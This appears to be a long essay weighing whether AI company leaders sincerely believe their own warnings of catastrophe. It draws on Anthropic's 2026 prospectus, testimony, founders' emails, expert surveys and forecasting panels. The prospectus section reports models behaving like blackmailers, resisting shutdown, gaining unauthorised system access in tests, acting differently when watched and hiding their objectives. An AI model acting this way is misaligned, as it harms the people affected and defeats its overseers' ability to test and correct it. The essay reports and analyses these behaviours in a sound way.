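Anthropic sent its first confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June 2026. It amended the draft five times in private before publishing the prospectus on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The public version has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Some of the risk pages cover ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff or a large customer.

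In the most quoted passage, which concerns advanced AI systems in general, Anthropic wrote that without enough safeguards and oversight they "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them, turn them into weapons or give them a high degree of autonomy. The warning is conditional, so a reader who trusts Anthropic's safeguards could accept it and still see little danger in Claude. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points out that Anthropic acknowledged the concern exists even "within our organization". That is a mild description of what Hubinger had written on X in September, and it leaves open whether the company itself shares the concern.

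Anthropic was more direct about its own models in a draft that leaked in September, writing that developing highly advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm". *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) also quotes a passage on "self-preserving behaviors", including attempts to "resist shutdown" and to hide or manipulate information. Most leaders' interview estimates leave it unclear whether they refer to their own company's work. Anthropic's draft does connect the company's work to the danger, although "harm" could mean something far smaller than extinction.

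Some of the passages describe past incidents. Anthropic disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that the company found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

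Anthropic also told investors that its models might improve faster than it could develop, test and put in place the measures to make them safe. Several of the reasons it gave are specific:

- Models that recognise when people are testing them may behave differently, which limits what the tests can show.
- Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure whether they do what people intend "may decline as a result".
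- Claude now writes much of Anthropic's code and does an increasing share of its research, including its safety research. A flaw in one model could therefore pass into the next, where it would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release are judgement calls, and that Anthropic said it could not guarantee it would get them right. These admissions could be more useful to a critic than the phrase "existential risks", because they concern the company's control over its own products. They make it hard to believe that Anthropic's leaders think their safeguards are certain to work.

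The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, contrary to press coverage, the filing plays down the danger of AI "quite a lot" to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as routine engineering. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If he is right, the company told investors that its business depends on a process it thinks could outrun its safeguards. That would be evidence that Anthropic saw the danger and chose to go on, which is part of recklessness, but it would not show that the choice was unjustified.

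The passage on insurance comes closest to indicating the size of the harm. Anthropic wrote that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover the losses. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this to the early years of insurance against hacking, when insurers added exclusions to their ordinary policies before a specialised market developed. Losses too large for the insurance industry could still fall far short of extinction. Insurers may also turn down a risk for lack of data to price it, so the passage does not imply that Anthropic thinks such an incident is likely.

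### Why a prospectus lists so many dangers

Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. US securities law encourages them to do so.

SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company doesn't have to say how likely each danger is, and Anthropic's warning about existential risk gives no probability.

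Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or omitted one that it needed. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the officers who signed the filing and the banks that underwrote the sale can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to offer shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In an offering of that size, leaving out a material fact because it is awkward to disclose could lead to very large claims.

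A company can also face securities claims for describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already arrived. Reuters' *Do hypothetical risk disclosures give rise to securities claims?* (2023) explains that most courts find such a warning misleading only if the harm had already occurred or was nearly certain. But in 2023 a federal appeals court went further in a case about Forescout, a cybersecurity company that had agreed to a takeover. The buyer called to say it was considering backing out. Three days later Forescout said publicly that it looked forward to completing the deal, and did not mention the call. Forescout argued that it had warned shareholders the deal might run into difficulty, but the court held that it could not rely on general warnings while withholding a specific sign of trouble.

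For the same reason, Anthropic's lawyers had a strong incentive to disclose the blackmail and the break-ins. If they had written only that models "could" resist shutdown, when the company had already seen models try, investors might later have called the warning misleading. The statements about past behaviour are therefore among the most reliable in the prospectus. A false account of what the company had observed would be much easier to disprove than a false account of its fears.

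Warnings can protect a company as well. Eichenberger and Zelichov, who defend companies in such cases, argue in *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk For Companies* that risk factors should help reduce liability for forecasts that turn out wrong. The 1995 law they cite does not cover a company's first public offering, but courts have a similar rule that specific warnings around a forecast make it less likely to mislead. The Supreme Court has also held that judges must read a statement of opinion together with its hedges and disclaimers.

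By contrast, a company risks little by warning too much. If Anthropic warns of a disaster that never happens, no shareholder has an obvious reason to sue. In 2020 the SEC changed its rules to try to make risk sections shorter and less generic, but Deloitte and USC Marshall's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* found that the average section among the large companies in the S&P 500 had since grown from 12.2 pages to 13.7. Andrew Lee, a lawyer at Jones Walker, calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive" and says that comparison with other companies often influences it. For that reason, Lee (2025) cautions in *What Corporate America Fears About AI* that the disclosures don't necessarily reveal which risks companies think are most serious.

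SEC staff can also add to the length, because they may ask a company to say more about particular risks while they review the confidential drafts. Anthropic may therefore have written some of its warnings in response to such requests. But the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, carries a standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

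Fear of a lawsuit over extinction can't explain the warning, since extinction would leave no shareholders to sue and no courts to hear them. But a smaller disaster, or a public panic after another company's disaster, could ruin the share price and leave many people able to sue. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm.

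Amodei's remarks gave the lawyers another reason to include the warning. He had been giving estimates of 10% or more since 2023, so a prospectus without it would have left out a risk that the company's chief executive had repeatedly described to reporters. We shouldn't count the prospectus and the interviews as independent evidence, because the lawyers may have included the warning partly because of the interviews.

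### How much the warning proves

The State of AI, a website that follows the industry, argues that existential risk had for five years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from its competitors. A filing that officers and directors sign ought to be different. This is plausible, since a warning might frighten investors away. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the L.A. Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that ordinary investors had "every reason to question that path".

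Yet the warning does not seem to have deterred many investors. They reportedly placed orders for about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. As thezvi notes, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically, and so will any other investment. A selfish investor can therefore ignore extinction when choosing between investments, however likely she thinks it is.

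The warning may have helped sell the shares. In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders wrote that they had started the company in large part to help the world gain the benefits of AI and "avoid its dangers". Boston 25 News described the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Marketing could therefore explain warnings in the prospectus as well as those made at conferences, but it does not easily explain the less flattering admissions about tests that no longer work well and models that hide what they are doing.

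A rough calculation helps to separate what the warning shows from what it leaves open. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that Anthropic's leaders put the chance of extinction at 25% or at 1%. Leaders who believed the higher figure would almost certainly include a warning, say with a probability of 95%. Leaders who believed the lower figure would have lawyers urging them to include it anyway, so say 80%. Once we see the warning, the probability that they believe the higher figure is

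0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54, or 54%.

We put the probability at 50% before we read the prospectus, so we have learned very little about how likely the company's leaders think extinction is. The prospectus does show that the company had notice of the danger, because a company that had never considered the possibility could not have written the passage. Nobody who signed the filing can claim to have been unaware of the danger after 26 October 2026.

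The 80% may be too high, because other companies with similar lawyers have not written similar warnings. Wang and Soni report that few companies, if any, have suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction, and Mills calls Anthropic the first in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages (14%) in the main body of its prospectus to risks, compared with 28% of Anthropic's whole filing. Musk, who heads SpaceX, has given estimates close to Amodei's. If only 30% of companies whose leaders believed the lower figure would include the warning, seeing it would raise the 50% to 76%, a much bigger change than if 80% would.

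Still, Anthropic differs from SpaceX in ways unrelated to how worried its leaders are. Anthropic sells only AI, while SpaceX also has a large rocket business to describe. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", so a threat to humanity also threatens what the company has promised to do. I would put more weight on the fact that Anthropic included the warning than on the length of its risk section. By Mills's count that section has 69,800 words, but the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 even though no one suggested that its computers might cause human extinction.

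A mildly worded filing does not show that a company's leaders are calm about AI. In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that some uses of AI would "present ethical issues and may have broad effects on society", according to Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024). A year earlier Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, had signed the statement on extinction. Meta warned investors about misinformation and bias, and Microsoft warned them about copyright and security. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to go public. Its draft was still private at the end of September, and the L.A. Times reported that Altman had signalled the company would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks.

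### Testimony to Congress and the United Nations

A witness before Congress faces different pressures than a company selling shares does. Only a knowing lie is a crime, so a vague answer or an honest guess that turns out to be wrong carries almost no legal risk.

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted the line from Altman's 2015 blog post about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not said what he feared most. Altman then said his worst fear was that the field, the technology and the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite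 wrong".

This was less explicit than what he had written on his blog eight years earlier, and less explicit than the one-sentence statement on extinction that he signed two weeks later, when he was not under oath. So he does not seem to have described his fears more fully under threat of perjury. He also had a reason to sound somewhat alarmed, because he was urging the senators to create an agency to license powerful AI models. His support for licensing does little to show whether his alarm was sincere. People who favour the marketing reading think such rules would suit a company that is already ahead, but they would also make sense to someone who was sincerely worried.

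Amodei gave the same subcommittee a more definite warning on 25 July 2023. He said there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI systems would be able to supply the missing steps in making biological weapons, which would allow many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. He described losing control of highly autonomous systems as a longer-term problem that could, at the extreme, threaten all of humanity. His prepared statement contained no figure like the one he gave Fortune's interviewer that month.

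The testimony is in one respect better evidence than the interview, because it specified an event and a period, so others could check the prediction. The phrase "substantial risk" is also close to the wording used to define recklessness. But Amodei was describing where AI in general was heading, and he was asking Congress to act on it. Someone who publicly asks for tighter rules on his own industry is not obviously disregarding the risk, even if he keeps building the technology in the meantime.

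Altman and Amodei also addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Speakers there are not under oath and hope to influence the governments they address, so as evidence of sincerity, their remarks are closer to a public speech than to testimony in Congress.

### The founders' emails in *Musk v. OpenAI*

People who address senators and investors want to persuade them, so their private messages can be more revealing. Some of these became public after Musk sued OpenAI and his fellow co-founder Altman in 2024, arguing that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund. Musk quoted old emails in his court filings, and OpenAI published others in reply.

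On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Within two weeks the press was quoting his line about the end of the world and great companies. The email makes it harder to treat that line as his whole attitude, because in it he discussed the same subject privately and without joking.

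The email also contains an early form of the replacement defence. Altman wrote it before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI company to defend, so he didn't invent the defence later, once people had begun to ask why AI leaders were building something they feared. The email doesn't show that the defence is correct, because Altman assumed that nobody could stop AI and didn't estimate how much safer the world would be if Google came second. The following month he proposed that safety should be a "first-class requirement" of the new laboratory, and Musk agreed.

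In these private messages, Altman was asking for support from Musk, a very rich man who had already publicly called AI an existential threat. Altman therefore had good reason to stress the danger even if he cared only about the project. The emails are stronger evidence of Musk's fear than of Altman's, because Musk had nobody to win over. In 2016 he wrote to colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if the company won.

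Musk was worried there about one company ruling the world, which is a different catastrophe from extinction. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two more of OpenAI's founders, raised a similar concern in a September 2017 email to Musk. They reminded him that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and objected to a company structure that would allow him to become the dictator. These emails show that the founders took AI seriously as a source of power well before it had made them any money, but not that they expected it to kill everyone.

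In December 2025, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified about extinction risk in the case. He is not one of OpenAI's founders, so his testimony is evidence about how dangerous AI is, but not much evidence of what the founders believed. The lawsuit concerned what the founders had promised one another about OpenAI's mission, so a verdict for either side could not establish how likely any of them thought a catastrophe was.

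The emails are also old, and the two sides chose which to quote. Altman's view in 2015, when nobody knew how to build anything like today's models, may be a poor guide to his view now. The private conversations Coxon described are far more recent, but he has not published any.

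## What surveys and forecasting panels find

The head of an AI company may talk about catastrophe to impress investors or influence regulators. A university researcher has little to gain from giving alarming answers to a survey that doesn't name her. If many such researchers give estimates like the leaders', it is harder to argue that nobody could honestly believe those numbers. Their answers also help show whether the leaders' views are reasonable, at least in the sense that well-informed people share them.

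### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth and latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. The answers therefore predate the events that alarmed the public in the summer and autumn of 2026.

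In the best-known result, from 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site attributes the figure to "attendees" of two conferences, but AI Impacts had invited people who had published papers there, a more select group. More importantly, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answers therefore estimate the risk if such machines exist, not the overall chance of disaster.

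AI Impacts also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The estimates were about as high as those for "extremely bad" outcomes. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* took this as a sign that respondents had not been counting lesser disasters as "extremely bad". But the more specific wording still covers more than extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the estimates.

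The table compares the last three surveys. Grace and colleagues reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the 2024 figures come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
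| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 48%, for an "extremely bad" outcome |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 38% to 51%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 51%, for extinction or similar disempowerment |

The means are much higher than the medians, at 16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024, because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. The median doubled between those two surveys, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The doubling overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. If 51 researchers out of 100 say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if two of the 51 switch to 10%.

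In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Amodei, with his 75% and 25%, is similarly hopeful but worried. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment a chance of 25% or more, so if he meant something that severe, his 25% was high but not unusual.

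The similar numbers given by people with nothing to sell weaken the view that leaders' estimates are marketing. They don't show that any particular leader is sincere, since a leader who wanted a frightening but respectable number could have taken one from the surveys. The surveys are also limited evidence of opinion inside the frontier developers. According to Portfolio, their staff are probably under-represented, because the companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its survey list.

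Researchers who agree that the risk is serious may still disagree about what to do. When researchers were asked in 2024 which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than the current pace, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted after a year of break-ins by AI agents, but the gap could also be due to the surveys asking different people different questions.

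### How wording changes the estimates

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. The first asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, the second for the probability that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI systems, and the third for the probability that AI advances cause it within 100 years. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. But in 2023 the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general.

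Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggested in its discussion of the 2022 results that the true median may lie close to the divide between 5% and 10%. That is plausible, but the mention of losing control may also have made disaster seem more likely by bringing a vivid story to mind.

Wording has a larger effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that Grace and her colleagues can't fully account for it either.

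The most extreme example comes from a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues. They told some respondents about unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of respondents who gave percentages. A millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

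AI Impacts doubts that its respondents mean a tiny risk when they write 5%. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole percentage would presumably write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which would be very strange answers if they meant a tiny risk. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not. If careful thought made the risk look tiny, we would expect their estimates to be lower.

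These are good arguments that the researchers are seriously worried, but they don't show that 5% is closer to their real belief than 2% or 10%. The leaders' estimates have the same problem. They have nearly always given percentages, often to an interviewer who asked for one. If the interviewer had talked about lightning first, some leaders might have given a far smaller number just as sincerely.

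### Who answers, and who refuses

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics also declined, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is.

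AI Impacts tries to keep people who are worried about AI from being overrepresented by making its invitation vague. In 2023 it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. It also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as everyone else's, so an influx of committed activists cannot explain the result. But some of these respondents could not remember ever having thought about the subject, and an estimate made up on the spot is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is.

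The response rate fell to 10% in 2024, which leaves more room for bias. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thinks the risk is negligible, about 760 published researchers gave it a 10% chance or higher, though they would make up less than 4% of the people AI Impacts contacted. The true share is surely between that and a majority.

Estimates depend on who is asked, and groups that gather because of their interest in AI risk give much higher ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% from an audience at Harvard University that was asked a version of the AI Impacts question. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety answered a survey ahead of a summit they were to attend. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

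Extinction appears less prominent when surveys ask researchers what they worry about most. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about harms that have already begun. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

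Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the researchers who answered the same question in 2023, that range was 0% to 70%. But the models' agreement is not independent evidence of the risk, and citing their 10% in support of the researchers' 10% may count the same opinions twice. The models learned from human writing, which probably includes the published surveys, and developers shaped their answers further during training. The models referred to surveys, experts or similar sources in 18% of their explanations.

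### Experts and superforecasters

Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to see whether argument could bring people's estimates closer together. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections a few months or years ahead. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or extreme risks in general.

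Experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate expert and superforecaster teams, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could revise their numbers at each stage. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a gap that Kauk describes as roughly an order of magnitude. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Both estimates are lower than the AI Impacts medians, but they cover only extinction and only the period to 2100.

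There are two reasons to give the superforecasters' estimates more weight: they have proved their skill, and the experts may have chosen their field because they were already worried. But when the institute later scored the tournament's short-term forecasts, it found that both groups had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is some reason to distrust the lowest estimates of danger, although AI can improve quickly without becoming catastrophic.

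By spring 2026, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel expected faster progress than the experts did, at least in software. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert gave even odds by 2030. If superforecasters remain much less worried about extinction than experts, they can't justify it just by saying that AI is improving slowly.

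The same panel also forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's polling the best attempt so far to find out whether AI will kill everyone. The article's answer was "probably not", though it described the odds as still worryingly high. The panel's forecast is not an estimate of extinction, because a catastrophe could meet the 10% threshold, with more than 800 million deaths, and leave most of humanity alive.

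Other researchers set a much lower bar for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines it as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause financial losses that large. The paper describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after learning what the others think. In late 2025, the 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if business continued as usual. With practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five.

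The participants also said that developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, had the most responsibility for dealing with these risks, and that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable. These judgments support part of the case against the companies without relying on anyone's estimate of extinction risk, but they don't show that the companies have failed to meet their responsibility.

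### Why experts disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown.

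Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. This may mean that some sceptics have rejected arguments they don't know. But familiarity could also result from concern, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. And a researcher can know a great deal about how AI systems fail without knowing the vocabulary of AI safety. AI Impacts found that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, which suggests that ignorance is not the main source of disagreement.

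Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of respondents in the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That overstates the disagreement, since about three-quarters gave at least 1%. Some of the disagreement may also be about how people will respond to the danger. One reader replied to Hanania that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Two people who agree about how dangerous unrestricted AI would be could therefore give very different forecasts if only one of them expects governments to act.

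### Can anyone check the estimates?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she rates 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can test their calibration every day. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that AI experts necessarily lack a track record of predicting AGI, and nobody can build a record of predicting human extinction.

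Survival would tell us surprisingly little about who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036 and another gives it 0.1%. If we are still here in 2036, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. The evidence favours the second by a ratio of only

0.999 / 0.90 = 1.11.

If we had thought both equally likely to be right, we should now give the calmer one a probability of about 53%.

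Researchers can instead score forecasts of smaller, earlier events, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel. This shows who understands the pace of AI development, but someone who accurately predicts what next year's models can do may still misjudge whether people can control much more powerful ones. Shorter-range predictions about AI systems escaping control or helping terrorists would be more useful, although success with those wouldn't prove that a forecaster's 10% estimate for extinction was right.

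### What this means for the charge against the leaders

Thousands of published researchers had answered survey questions about the danger of an AI catastrophe, and their median estimate of its probability was at least 5%. By 2023 at the latest, no head of a frontier developer could plausibly say that only a few eccentrics believed in the danger. A leader might still have had good reasons to disagree with the researchers, but could hardly claim to be surprised if the danger turned out to be real.

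The spread of the estimates gives him a better defence. A critic can't say that he "knew" the risk was 10% or 25%, because nobody knows that, and a group of skilled forecasters put the chance of extinction this century well below 1%. But a leader who is unsure which group to believe still has to take the higher estimate into account. If he gives equal weight to the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament, his own estimate of extinction by 2100 should be

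(3% + 0.38%) / 2 ≈ 1.7%.

To get below 1%, he would have to give the superforecasters more than three-quarters of the weight. He also couldn't rely on a low estimate that assumes governments will restrain companies like his while he argues against that restraint.

A leader who sincerely believes in a 25% risk of catastrophe can't excuse himself by citing superforecasters whose lower estimates he rejected at the time. If the superforecasters are right, it is a separate moral question whether he should be blamed for the risk he believed he was creating or the much smaller one he created.

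## What the companies' conduct says about their leaders' beliefs

Surveys show that a 25% estimate is a respectable opinion, but a person's conduct might be better evidence of whether they believe the estimate they give. AI leaders who warn of catastrophe and keep building AI may believe their warnings and feel they have no choice, or they may be exaggerating. Continuing to build doesn't settle the question, but it would help to know whether they ever choose a safer course when it delays their work.

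### Three readings of the warnings

On the sincere reading, the leaders believe roughly what they say and build AI anyway, because they think the benefits justify the risk or that others would do it worse. Coxon and Hubinger take this view of their colleagues at Anthropic. Dave Karpf, who often dissects essays by technology executives, agrees more grudgingly about Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He doesn't extend the same trust to Altman or Musk.

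The hedging reading treats a warning as a way for the speaker to protect himself. If AI causes a disaster, he can say he saw it coming, and if it doesn't, few people will hold the warning against him. Lawyers say something similar about risk factors in a prospectus, but hardly anyone explains the leaders' interviews purely this way. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suspect that some executives heard the arguments about superintelligence and worried about looking stupid if they dismissed them. These executives then said that AI might end the world, but didn't take in what that would mean. As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Altman's 2015 line about the end of the world and great companies, in which they find no grief or horror.

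A calm tone is weak evidence, though, because people can get used to a danger they believe in. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this when they describe AI researchers exchanging estimates of catastrophe that would appal a bridge engineer. People who sound calm may also be hiding their fear, as Coxon reported.

Some critics see the warnings as marketing, meant to advertise AI or to shape regulation. Quartz leaned towards advertising, calling Amodei's January 2026 essay "a positioning statement". David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, thinks the aim is to shape regulation and calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture".

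If only one of these readings were true of a company's leaders, we would expect roughly the following conduct.

| Conduct | If the warnings are sincere | If they are hedges | If they are marketing or regulatory strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Heavy spending, including on work that customers never see | Enough to show a court or a journalist | Work that improves the product or earns headlines |
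| Pauses | Some, even when they are expensive and no accident has happened | Only after an accident | Short, cheap and well publicised |
| Laws | Support for binding rules that also hurt the company | Little interest either way | Support for rules that hurt rivals more |
| Private talk | At least as worried as in public | Less worried than in public | Hardly worried at all |

Real people have mixed motives, so a leader could fit more than one column. Karpf's view of Amodei is an example.

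### Does doom sell?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for what outside critics do when they take a company's boasts at face value and turn them into warnings, which advertises the product they are attacking (Belshaw, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*). Belshaw connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that he says Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. Doctorow means the overblown claim that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. Anyone who warns the public about mind control helps Meta make that claim.

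Applying the idea to AI leaders stretches it, because they are warning about their own products. But the mechanism could be the same, since people who hear that an AI system might overpower humanity may conclude that it can also handle a company's invoices.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, thinks AI executives' warnings of existential risk are aimed mainly at governments. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the executives with cigarette companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do the opposite and fill the debate with future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He points out that US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse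 of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the one-sentence statement on extinction, then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. He writes that she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law.

This is decent evidence that the warnings changed what politicians talked about, but weaker evidence of why the leaders gave them, since a sincere warning could have had the same effect. Kayser-Bril's contrast with other industries also weakens his argument. He says that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe. If warning people that a product might kill them were good for business, some other industry would probably have discovered this by now.

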